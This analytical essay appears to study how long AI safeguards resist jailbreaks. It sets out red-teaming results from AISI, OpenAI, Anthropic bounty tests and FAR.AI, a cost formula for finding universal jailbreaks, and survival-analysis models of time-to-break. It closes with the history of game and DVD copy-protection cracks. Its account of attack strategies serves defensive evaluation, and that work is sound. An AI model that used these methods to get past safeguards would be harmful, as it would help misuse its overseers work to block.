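On release day, an outsider has the product and whatever other people have posted about it. AISI often has much more. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and its internal policy guidance. OpenAI also switched off individual defences so that the testers could attack the others separately. This kind of help should let a tester find a jailbreak sooner than an equally skilled outsider would, so the tester's break time understates how long the outsider needs.

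AISI's test of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 had an unusually clear definition of success. OpenAI supplied a set of malicious cyber requests, and AISI's jailbreak worked on all of them, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the jailbreak took six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version.

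AISI tested GPT-5.6 in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking the system again after OpenAI improved it. The testers knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. They found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI reproduced and countered the specific techniques before release, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

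OpenAI had also run automated attacks on GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours of computing time on a single A100 chip. It measured success by how many tasks the jailbroken model could complete on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Its best universal jailbreak barely affected the model's abilities: with blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack at first succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and on none after further repairs. Counting completed tasks is a better measure of success than getting a forbidden answer in a chat window, because an attacker needs the model to keep working through hundreds of steps. But the amount of computing time was a poor predictor of how the system would fare against a few experts, who kept breaking it in an afternoon or so.

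OpenAI reports a better outcome for GPT-6 Astra. Four private red teams looked for jailbreaks that unlocked prohibited behaviour without making the model much less capable, and none found one that met the criteria. The teams had some inside information, including which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI doesn't say in its account of this test how many hours they worked, so the result doesn't show how much testing time the safeguards withstood. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing exploits, and the company says it has added countermeasures.

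Astra also resisted far more of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the most severe biological requests, Astra resisted 98.2% of the prompts and Sol resisted 10.3%. On cyber requests, the figures were 91.5% and 59.0%. These figures probably overstate the improvement, since OpenAI's tests include jailbreaks chosen because they had worked in earlier rounds, and older models are bound to do badly on those.

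AISI does not seem to have published a break time for Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of pre-release testing for Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). If this becomes common, outsiders will have to rely more on developers' own accounts for the models that matter most.

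### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has tried a different approach, paying many people to attack a safeguard and counting the hours they spend without breaking it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first such test and is named after the system that Anthropic later used for its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To win, a participant had to use one technique to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, the 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

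However, the average participant spent only about 16 hours, far less than the 50-hour average for the few who broke Anthropic's early classifiers in other tests. Many of the 183 may have stopped long before they would have succeeded, so their 3,000 hours are weaker evidence than the same total from fewer people who each tried for a month.

The prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be usable. A classifier that blocks everything would pass any red-teaming test, so the time it takes to break a classifier means little without its false refusal rate. Anthropic built a version that raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

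In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a more practical version of the classifiers for a week. The 339 participants spent around 3,700 hours, not much more than in the earlier test. This time four people got past all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The classifiers, questions and participants were all different from the earlier test, and each of these could have changed the outcome.

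*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. This suggests that Anthropic made the classifiers less annoying without making them much weaker. A month later, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies and colleagues) presented an automated method that built universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. Since a program can now do the searching, it is less reassuring that human red-teamers spent many hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

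In a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, nearly five times GPT-5.6 Sol's 1%. OpenAI therefore achieved some of the extra protection by accepting more false refusals.

### Different thresholds for a universal jailbreak

Testers who report that they found no universal jailbreak are not all ruling out the same thing.

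| Tester | What counts as universal |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the first bounty test | One technique gets detailed answers to all ten questions |
| UK AI Security Institute | An attack works across a range of malicious requests |
| OpenAI, in private firms' tests of GPT-5.6 | An attack gets prohibited output on multiple examples |
| FAR.AI | An attack works on at least 75% of 72 requests in one domain |

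A technique that works on 80% of requests would easily pass the threshold of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. If its chance of success were the same and independent for each question, it would get answers to all ten of Anthropic's questions on a single try only about 11% of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). A persistent attacker could rephrase the questions that failed, so the real figure would be higher. OpenAI's threshold is the easiest to meet, but the company uses it only to decide which attacks to test further on longer benchmarks such as CyberGym.

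A jailbreak's success rate is an imprecise measure of its danger, because the danger also depends on which requests it works on. A technique that works on 90% of requests may fail on the step where an attacker is stuck, while one that works on half may be enough for an attacker who needs only those.

### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

To compare companies on equal terms, FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them automatically (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). They drew 1,000 combinations at random from more than 100 million possibilities, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

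FAR.AI tested these 1,500 candidates on 72 dangerous requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, explosive, cyber, and combined radiological and nuclear threats. Running every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so a candidate first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of another 24. Those that passed were tested on all 72, and FAR.AI called a candidate universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of them (75%).

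An AI grader judged whether each answer complied with the request, whether it was relevant and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. People checked 600 answers and found that the grader had counted 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. FAR.AI therefore probably undercounted successful jailbreaks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 built by an expert |
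|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

These counts include any jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain. Skill made a large difference, with about 6% of the random candidates breaking Grok 4.5 compared with 77% of the expert's.

FAR.AI estimated the cost of a jailbreak in two ways. For its headline figures, it divided its spending on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The average was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok's average in the cyber domain alone was $24. These averages apply to someone collecting as many jailbreaks as possible. An attacker needs only one, so the appendix to FAR.AI's report separately estimates the cost of finding the first.

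That estimate assumes an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit and works through the candidates in random order. The attacker screens each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. If it passes, the attacker keeps testing until it has had 103 attempts, and stops searching once a candidate proves to work at least 75% of the time. With slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

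cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (N / W) × D

Here, c is the average price of one attempt, which depends on the length of the text and the developer's fees. The share of candidates that pass the screen is s, so the term in square brackets is the average number of attempts per candidate. N is the number of candidates in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both the screen and the full test. The attacker therefore has to go through N / W candidates, on average, to find one that works. D is a correction for near-duplicates.

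The number 103 comes from a standard calculation of sample size. The attacker wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a technique whose true success rate is only 75%, and at least an 80% chance of accepting one whose true rate is 85%. This requires

n = [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 103

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of the candidates pass the screen, and 20 out of 1,000 would pass both tests. The attacker then makes 17.5 attempts per candidate on average and goes through 50 candidates, for a total of 875 attempts and about $44. Without the screen, each candidate would need 103 attempts, and the total cost would be almost six times as high.

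The correction D raises the estimated cost when the successful candidates are variations on one idea. FAR.AI compares the building blocks they share to work out how many distinct successes there are. If D were 3 in the example, the cost would rise from $44 to about $131. This step is debatable, because someone who draws candidates at random from a fixed pool will find a working one equally soon whether or not the working ones resemble each other. The correction is a reasonable way to credit a model for having one weakness instead of ten, but it probably overstates what an attacker would pay.

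| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

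These figures can't be mixed with the headline averages. Cyber is Grok's weakest domain by average cost per jailbreak, at $24, but the most expensive of the four domains where FAR.AI broke the model when measured by the cost of finding the first jailbreak. Many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been near-duplicates, which would lower the average cost and raise the estimated cost of finding the first.

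FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also goes further than the technical results. It claims that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. In the technical results, $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. In biology, where developers have worked hardest on safeguards, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, even among the expert's candidates.

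### The $14,200 floor

FAR.AI could not calculate a price where it found no universal jailbreak, because W would be zero, so it used a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If a share p of all candidate combinations were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be (1 − p) to the power of 1,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, or three divided by 1,000. FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the combinations are universal, and that an attacker would have to try at least 333 of them on average to find one.

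A total of $14,200 works out to about $43 per candidate, or 41 cents per attempt if every candidate gets all 103 attempts. But an attacker who screens candidates would give up on most of them after eight attempts. Against a model that blocks nearly everything, the formula would then give a floor of roughly $1,100. Timm and colleagues report $14,200 whether or not the attacker screens, so the figure is probably too high for attackers who do. Even $1,100 is at least five times what it cost to break Grok 4.5 in any domain where FAR.AI succeeded, so the ranking of the models doesn't change, but the gap of more than a hundredfold that FAR.AI announced may not hold.

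The floor applies to average spending, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. It is the same for every model in which FAR.AI found nothing, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5's safeguards are stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

FAR.AI's most important restriction was leaving out adaptive attacks, which use the model's responses to improve the next attempt. It excluded them because they were too expensive to run at this scale, but acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. This matters for GPT-5.5, for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in any domain during the same project, although AISI's experts had built one for cyberattacks in six hours. OpenAI had changed the safeguards in between, which may explain part of the difference, but AISI's attackers, unlike FAR.AI's candidates, could also learn from each failure.

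A developer could therefore cite FAR.AI's result as evidence that its model resists recycled public techniques. This evidence is useful because *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that an internet user could find some of the successful building blocks in about 15 minutes. But the result is not evidence that the model would resist a capable person who studies it.

### What hours and dollars leave out

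A break time in hours doesn't include the years the testers spent developing their skills. OpenAI says that many of its outside red-teamers build up knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next, so six hours from such a person may draw on much more earlier work. AISI also usually gives one time for one team, while the safety case by Clymer and colleagues needs the full distribution. A tester's working time also doesn't translate directly into days after release, when many more people are trying at once.

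Dollar costs are easier to compare across companies, but FAR.AI's figures cover only the fees for using the model. They leave out the labour of building the toolkit and the cost of replacing accounts that a developer bans. The $102 estimate is far too low for an attacker starting from nothing, and it may be too high for one who already knows which techniques tend to work, as the expert's success rate against Grok suggests. FAR.AI says the figures are not market prices. The figures also don't show whether an attacker who fails against one model would switch to another.

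Neither unit measures how much an attacker gains. FAR.AI's graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct, and AISI warns that compliance may not reflect the real risk if the information is wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. Jailbreaks used to make models noticeably less capable, but Timm and colleagues cite recent research indicating that this effect disappears as models improve. OpenAI's 83.0% on CyberGym is consistent with that research.

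Both units also describe the cost of finding a jailbreak, which an attacker who copies a published one doesn't have to pay.

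## Why a launch crowd breaks in sooner than a test team

Suppose a skilled person needs 100 hours on average to jailbreak a model, and each hour of work has the same chance of success however long the person has already searched. The time to success then follows an exponential distribution. The chance of success within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/100), which is 7.7% for someone who works for eight hours.

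If N such people work independently, the chance that all of them are still searching after t hours is e^(−Nt/100), and the first success comes after 100/N hours on average. That is six minutes for 1,000 people, or 10 hours if only 10 of them can find a jailbreak. The total is still 100 hours of skilled work, but many people share it at the same time.

Time-to-break is the calendar time from a model's release to the first known jailbreak of a stated kind. It depends on the evasion effort, how many people are trying, and how skilled they are. A model that takes 1,000 hours to jailbreak would last six minutes on average against 10,000 capable people, while one that takes 100 hours would last an hour against 100. The better-protected model would be jailbroken first because more people were trying.

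### What a clean test rules out

If a red team finds no jailbreak in H hours, the developer can be 95% confident that finding one takes at least H/3 hours on average. This is the rule of three again, applied to hours instead of candidates. The table compares such results with a launch day on which 1,000 people as skilled as the testers each attack the model for eight hours.

| Test hours without a jailbreak | Lowest average effort consistent with the test | Highest chance of a jailbreak on launch day |
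|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 hours | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 hours | Almost 100% |
| 30,000 | 10,000 hours | 55% |
| 300,000 | 100,000 hours | 7.7% |

The last column shows the worst case, and the real chance may be far lower. But to lower the worst case to 7.7%, the developer needs 300,000 hours of testing, roughly what 150 full-time staff work in a year.

Anthropic's two tests of its early classifiers come closest to a real comparison. In the first, invited testers found no universal jailbreak in two months. *Constitutional Classifiers* estimates from survey responses that they spent 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). By the rule of three, this implies that a universal jailbreak took at least about 1,570 hours on average. The public later spent about 3,700 hours on a newer version. At 1,570 hours each, that was enough time for two universal jailbreaks, and the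 public found one.

The public put in about 530 hours a day, compared with 77 for the invited group. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own announcement of the results, nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, and four people did on the sixth and seventh. At the invited group's pace, the first five days of work would have taken more than a month. The comparison is rough because the classifiers and questions differed. Participants in the public test also had an easier task than a real attacker, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic fixed nothing during the week.

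### How real crowds differ from the example

If it takes an hour just to try a technique on enough requests, nobody will find a universal jailbreak in six minutes. People also learn as they search, so their chance of success per hour isn't constant. If an attack needs 20 hours of groundwork, 1,000 people who each give up after two hours will never find it, even though they search for a combined 2,000 hours. A few persistent experts may therefore be a tougher test than a large crowd of casual users.

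Attempts overlap too, since many people start with the same well-known tricks. If 1,000 people try only 20 different approaches, they are worth about 20 independent searchers, and the first success takes five hours on average. Evidence from ordinary software suggests that overlap doesn't cancel the advantage of a crowd. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Each researcher could expect to find only a limited number, but the total grew faster than the number of researchers. This fits the theory that people with different skills and habits find different bugs.

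For the same reason, a developer can repair everything its testers find and still miss what an outsider finds. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the security engineer Ross Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds thousands, but probably not the attacker's bug. Anderson puts the chance that the defender has found it at 10%, but his figures give only 1%, which strengthens his point. He adds that a defender can avoid this problem by removing a whole class of bugs with one fix. A classifier that blocks a dangerous topic however the user phrases the request could do this for jailbreaks.

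Skill matters more than headcount. Suppose that 10 people in the crowd need 100 hours on average to find a jailbreak and the other 990 need 10,000. The first success takes about five hours on average, and the 10 experts are about as likely to achieve it as everyone else combined. If one more person joins who needs only two hours on average, the expected time to the first success drops to less than an hour and a half. A red team of 10 will probably not include that person, but a worldwide launch might.

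Techniques developed for earlier models can make the search unnecessary. 0DIN tested its catalogue of known jailbreaks on successive Claude models, and its *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished. The counts don't show how much each technique unlocks, but anyone who had one of the 11 could have used it as soon as Fable 5 came out.

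Familiarity helps attackers of ordinary software in the same way. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) examined 700 releases of popular programs and found a median of 110 days between a release and the first publicly reported exploitable flaw. In 77% of cases, that first flaw also affected an earlier version. When they included releases that were vulnerable from the start to an already public flaw, the median fell to 83 days. The time between release and first jailbreak may be much shorter for chatbots partly because each new model takes the same kind of input as the last, so attackers have little to relearn.

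Automated search lowers the cost further, and *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) found that more capable models are also more successful attackers.

The size of the crowd also changes over time. In the study by Maillart and colleagues, most discoveries came within weeks of a programme's launch, and the rate then declined roughly as 1/t^0.4, so the tenth week brought about 40% as many as the first. Researchers moved on to newer programmes, where rewards were easier to earn. If jailbreakers behave similarly, a model that survives its first month may keep holding up partly because fewer people are attacking it.

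### Estimating time-to-break across releases

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, could estimate a typical time-to-break from many releases. It requires a start date and a precisely defined event. The start date should be the day the public gets access to a particular model with particular safeguards, so it should have been reset when Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new classifier in July 2026. The event might be a published technique that independent testers confirm works on 75% of a fixed set of requests.

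A model with no known break still provides information, because its time-to-break must be longer than the time it has been available. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. The standard Kaplan–Meier method counts the model as at risk for as long as anyone observes it. On each day that a model breaks, the method multiplies the estimated share of models still unbroken by the fraction of at-risk models that did not break that day.

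Suppose that, of eight models, two break on day 1, one on day 3 and one on day 20. A developer withdraws another on day 5, before anyone breaks it, and the remaining three are unbroken a month after release.

| Day | Models at risk | Breaks | Estimated share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 6/8 = 75% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 75% × 5/6 = 62.5% |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 62.5% × 3/4 = 46.9% |

The share falls below half on day 20, so the median time-to-break is 20 days. Counting only the four broken models would give a median of two days.

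The method assumes that models drop out of observation for reasons unrelated to their risk of breaking. That assumption failed for Fable 5, which was suspended after three days in June 2026 because of a reported jailbreak.

With enough data, a Cox model could separate the strength of the safeguards from the size of the crowd:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here, h is the chance that someone breaks a model on day t if it hasn't been broken before then, h₀ is that chance for a baseline model, and x is a feature such as having a classifier. If e^β is 0.5, the feature halves the daily chance of a break. Researchers would include the number of users as a second feature so that they didn't mistake a popular model for a weak one.

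*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) has already applied these methods to jailbreaks, but it measures time in attempts. An automated attacker tried up to 10 strategies on each of 176 harmful tasks until one succeeded. The model's score is the sum of the shares of tasks jailbroken within one strategy, within two, and so on up to 10. A model jailbroken on 60% of tasks by the first strategy and on no more afterwards scores 6. If the same share is jailbroken only at the tenth strategy, the score is 0.6, although the usual success rate is the same. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) similarly measures robustness in rounds of conversation. Because these measures don't depend on how many people are trying, they are better than calendar time for comparing safeguards.

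Nobody seems to have compiled a dataset of dated jailbreaks like the one Clark and colleagues built for software flaws. They used public databases that assign each flaw a number and a date. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* notes that no comparable formal process exists for jailbreaks. Release dates are easy to find, but announcements often omit the exact model version, and hardly anyone reports how many people tried and failed.

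The measured time to a jailbreak can also depend on which event is counted. Among the five releases from GPT-5 to Grok 4.5 described earlier, the median time to a claim of at least one forbidden answer is about a day. If only universal jailbreaks that outsiders confirmed in the first few days count, these releases had none. FAR.AI later found universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, which shows only that one became possible at some point between the release and FAR.AI's test. The five releases are also a biased sample, because they attracted attention by being reported as jailbroken.

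### Why public reports mislead in both directions

A jailbreaker or security firm gets more publicity for being first than for being thorough, and a single forbidden answer is enough for a headline. Time-to-break therefore underestimates how long it takes to find a jailbreak that enables serious misuse. The publicity can also distort accounts of what followed. 0DIN attributes the suspension of Fable 5 to Pliny's viral jailbreak, whereas Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the government's order to a report by researchers at Amazon. As of June 30, Anthropic considered all reported jailbreaks of the model minor and knew of no universal one.

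Other breaks become public late or never, so time-to-break looks longer than it is. AISI found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 before its release. Researchers may report a technique privately to the developer, and criminals have good reason to keep theirs secret. The first break could have happened at any time up to the first public report. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) calls this kind of observation left-censored. There is also little reason to expect the first public break to be the most harmful.

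### Are attackers saving their best jailbreaks?

A blog post, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, argues that serious attackers may deliberately wait. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and repair, and the same jailbreak may be worth more on a later, more capable model. The post describes the value of waiting Δ months as

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

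where using the jailbreak today is worth 1. The first factor is the chance that it still works, which halves every h months. The second is what a working jailbreak is worth by then, on the assumption that its value grows by 1 each time model capabilities double, which takes τ months.

Each month of waiting reduces the chance of success at a proportional rate of ln 2/h and raises the value at a rate of 1/(τ + Δ). The attacker should wait until the two rates are equal, which gives

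Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

or zero if this is negative. The post sets τ at 4.3 months, an estimate from the AI evaluator METR of how fast the length of tasks that models can complete is doubling. Waiting then pays if the half-life is longer than about three months. With a half-life of 12 months, the best wait is 13 months, and it nearly doubles the expected value.

The conclusion depends on the half-life of secret jailbreaks, which nobody has measured. For secret software exploits, the post cites a median of about five years from RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), which drew on rare access to a private collection. Jailbreaks probably don't last nearly as long. 0DIN's count fell by 30% from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and by 88% from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. If secret techniques were lost at the 30% rate, saving one for the next model would make sense only if that model were worth at least 1.4 times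 as much to the attacker as the current one. At the 88% rate, it would have to be worth more than eight times as much. Secret techniques should last longer than catalogued ones because developers can't train against them directly, but a new classifier may still block them.

The formula also assumes that an attacker uses a jailbreak only once. Someone who can use it occasionally without being noticed doesn't have to choose between using it now and saving it for later. And a criminal who needs money this month, or expects a competitor to find the same technique, will put less weight on gains a year from now.

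The post's author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, by analogy with software exploits, but offers no direct evidence. The lack of serious public attacks is consistent with stockpiling, but also with a shortage of strong jailbreaks to save. A better test is whether strong attacks appear soon after a big jump in capability. Fable 5 was such a jump, and Anthropic's account of its first weeks contains no sign of them. This is only weak evidence against stockpiling, because the model was offline for most of that time and attackers may have attacked unnoticed or decided to wait longer.

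The post makes another argument that doesn't require anyone to hoard jailbreaks. Some people who could build strong attacks may not bother today because current models are too weak to be useful to them. As models improve, these people will join the crowd. Time-to-break would then fall even if safeguards stayed equally strong, and developers who relied on earlier models' records would underestimate the risk.

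### Using time-to-break in a safety case

Time-to-break is most useful for claims about attackers, such as novices, who can only copy published techniques, because they have to wait until someone publishes one that works. Anthropic's estimate of how often a universal jailbreak would be publicly available is one such claim, and its record from May 2025 to February 2026 is relevant evidence. That record is much less informative about attackers who can find or buy a jailbreak, or who already have one.

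A quick public break can refute a claim that safeguards would hold for weeks against the public, if the claim covers that kind of break. It doesn't show how much effort the evasion took, because one day of work by a large crowd could total 10 hours or 10,000. A long period without a break is also ambiguous unless the developer can show that capable people kept trying. The continuous red-teaming that Clymer and colleagues recommend would help, because it records hours of effort after the launch crowd has moved on.

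Developers should also avoid making a safety case depend on a forecast of how long the safeguards will hold. They can instead run the calculation that Clymer and colleagues propose for a sudden failure of all safeguards, and assume the failure happens on release day.

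## What copy protection gained by delaying cracks

Companies that sell copy protection for video games expect people to break it, sometimes on release day. Publishers buy it anyway because a big game earns much of its money in its first weeks, and delaying pirated copies for that long can be worth millions.

### Spyro and the aim of delay

In 1999, Insomniac Games released *Spyro 2* for the PlayStation with copy protection that checked that the game was running from an original disc. In a little over a week, pirates had a crack, an altered version of the program that runs without the check. For the next game, *Spyro: Year of the Dragon* (2000), the studio assumed that pirates would succeed eventually and tried only to slow them down, as Dodd explained in *Keeping the Pirates at Bay* (2001).

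Gavin Dodd, the programmer responsible, added a second layer that checked for changes to the program. It used checksums, which are numbers calculated from a block of data and normally change if the data does. A cracker can correct one checksum by adjusting a few more bits, so Dodd ran several overlapping ones on the same data and scattered them through the game. When a check failed, the game kept running but removed eggs and gems that the player needed later, or crashed in odd ways. Dodd expected crackers to play only briefly before releasing their work. Several faulty cracks came out, and pirates wasted discs on them and blamed one another.

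A working crack took more than two months, and the one for the European version took another month. Dodd says most games make 30 to 50% of their sales in the first two months. The protection took three to four weeks of one programmer's time, or slightly less than 2% of the programming budget. It also made testing harder, because the deliberate sabotage looked like ordinary bugs. Dodd thought the effort was worthwhile but admitted that its effect on piracy was extremely difficult to measure.

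He also noticed that strong protection can both reduce and increase the number of people attacking a game. It rules out crackers who lack the skill or the time, and it keeps the others busy, which delays their work on other protected games. But crackers enjoy a challenge, and the prestige of being first grows the longer a game stays uncracked. Paradox, the group that cracked *Year of the Dragon*, thanked the programmers for such interesting protection.

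### DVDs and Blu-ray

From 1996, the Content Scramble System (CSS) encrypted films on DVD so that only licensed players could show them. Manufacturers had their own player keys, and each disc carried many copies of its disc key, each encrypted with a different player key. If a player key leaked, the licensing body could leave the copy encrypted with that key off future discs.

In October 1999, Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, released DeCSS, a program that copied films from DVDs without their encryption, called CSS. He had written it with people he knew online, using a key from a software player whose maker had failed to hide it properly. Within weeks, other programmers showed that CSS was so weak that a home computer could work out disc keys without any player key, so withdrawing the leaked key would have achieved little. The studios couldn't switch to stronger encryption because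 the players in people's homes could decode only CSS, and they couldn't change discs already sold. Films already on DVD and those released on it later were therefore permanently exposed to copying.

CSS held for about three years, far longer than the protection on *Year of the Dragon*, but few people owned a DVD player then, and most of the sales it was supposed to protect came later. DVD sales still kept growing for years after DeCSS, perhaps because copying a film was slow and inconvenient for most people. So a permanent break doesn't have to ruin a business, although nobody knows how much more the studios would have earned if CSS hadn't been broken.

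The industry designed the next system, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), to keep working after keys leaked. It appeared in 2006 on Blu-ray and its rival, HD DVD. Each disc carries a block of data from which an approved player can calculate the key it needs. If a player's keys leak, the licensing body changes the block on later discs so that the leaked keys don't work on them but other players still do.

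Hackers began decrypting films that December. By February 2007, they had found a key that worked on all the discs released so far. The licensing body revoked the keys of a software player they had exploited, and its users had to install an update to watch new films. Discs with the changed block were due in shops in late May, but a key for those was reportedly circulating about a week earlier. Revocation can protect only discs that haven't been sold yet, and only until attackers find the next key.

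### Denuvo and the launch window

Denuvo, an Austrian company that the security firm Irdeto now owns, has sold protection for PC games since 2014. Its software hides parts of a game's code and checks for tampering while the game runs. In *Game piracy isn't dead but it is on life support* (2016), Thomas Goebl of Denuvo told Game Informer that some group would always find a crack and that it was "important to secure the first weeks after release". He believed publishers quickly recovered the cost, but he had only anecdotal evidence.

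Some games stayed protected far longer than others. The table draws on Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, with examples from Schneier's *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* (2017) and PCGamesInsider.biz.

| Period | How long Denuvo held |
|---|---|
| 2014 | About a month |
| The next major version | About a year and a half with hardly any cracks |
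| 2017 | Sometimes less than a day |
| 2018 | Three weeks for *Far Cry 5*, three months for *Assassin's Creed Origins* |
| 2020–2025 | Most games had no crack at all |
| 2026 | Hours for a bypass, weeks or longer for a full crack |

A publisher that bought Denuvo in early 2017 might have expected many months of protection and received a day. The long period with few cracks after 2020 also depended on there being very few people able and willing to make them. According to Tom's Hardware, apparently only two crackers, Empress and later voices38, were working on Denuvo in those years. A crack required rare skill and a lot of free time, and each game needed its own.

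In December 2025, a collective called MKDev used *Persona 5 Royal* to demonstrate a bypass that takes much less work per game than a full crack. A full crack removes Denuvo's checks from the game. The bypass leaves the game mostly unchanged and uses a hypervisor, a program that runs underneath Windows, to return false results to the checks. Pirates had *Resident Evil Requiem* within hours of its release in early 2026, and *Crimson Desert* on the day it came out. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026) reports that Irdeto promised updated protection at the end of March. The protection on a later release, *LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight*, was still reportedly defeated within hours, according to Techopedia (2026). PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* reports crackers' claim that they had bypassed every Denuvo game except those for virtual reality.

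To use the bypass, pirates have to turn off some of Windows' main security features and give an anonymous group's software complete control of their computer, so many prefer to wait for a full crack. Full cracks still take much longer. voices38 released one for *Requiem* about six weeks after launch, as Flores reported in *A Denuvo Game From 2026 Has Been Fully Cracked By Pirates*. According to TechSpot, *Doom: The Dark Ages* was the first major Denuvo game from 2025 to get a full crack, months after its release.

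Full cracks became more frequent during the summer of 2026. In September, crackers broke the protection on six games in 24 hours, though Notebookcheck points out that none had come out that year. A second cracker, 0xZeOn, cracked one of the six. If several more people started cracking games, new releases might lose their protection much sooner.

Denuvo has tried to reduce the number of attackers through the courts. In September, it sued voices38 in California over cracks of 26 games. It had never sued a cracker in a US court before, as far as Van der Sar knew when he wrote *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*. Denuvo didn't know who voices38 was and hoped to find out from Reddit, Discord and the games store Steam. By late November, Reddit had refused to hand over any information, the other two had nothing useful, and voices38 was still releasing cracks,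 according to Sobiraj's *Denuvo versus voices38* (2026). But the lawsuit may have scared off other people. A group known for hypervisor bypasses reportedly shut down in September after one member cited legal action as a concern, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026).

### What an early crack costs

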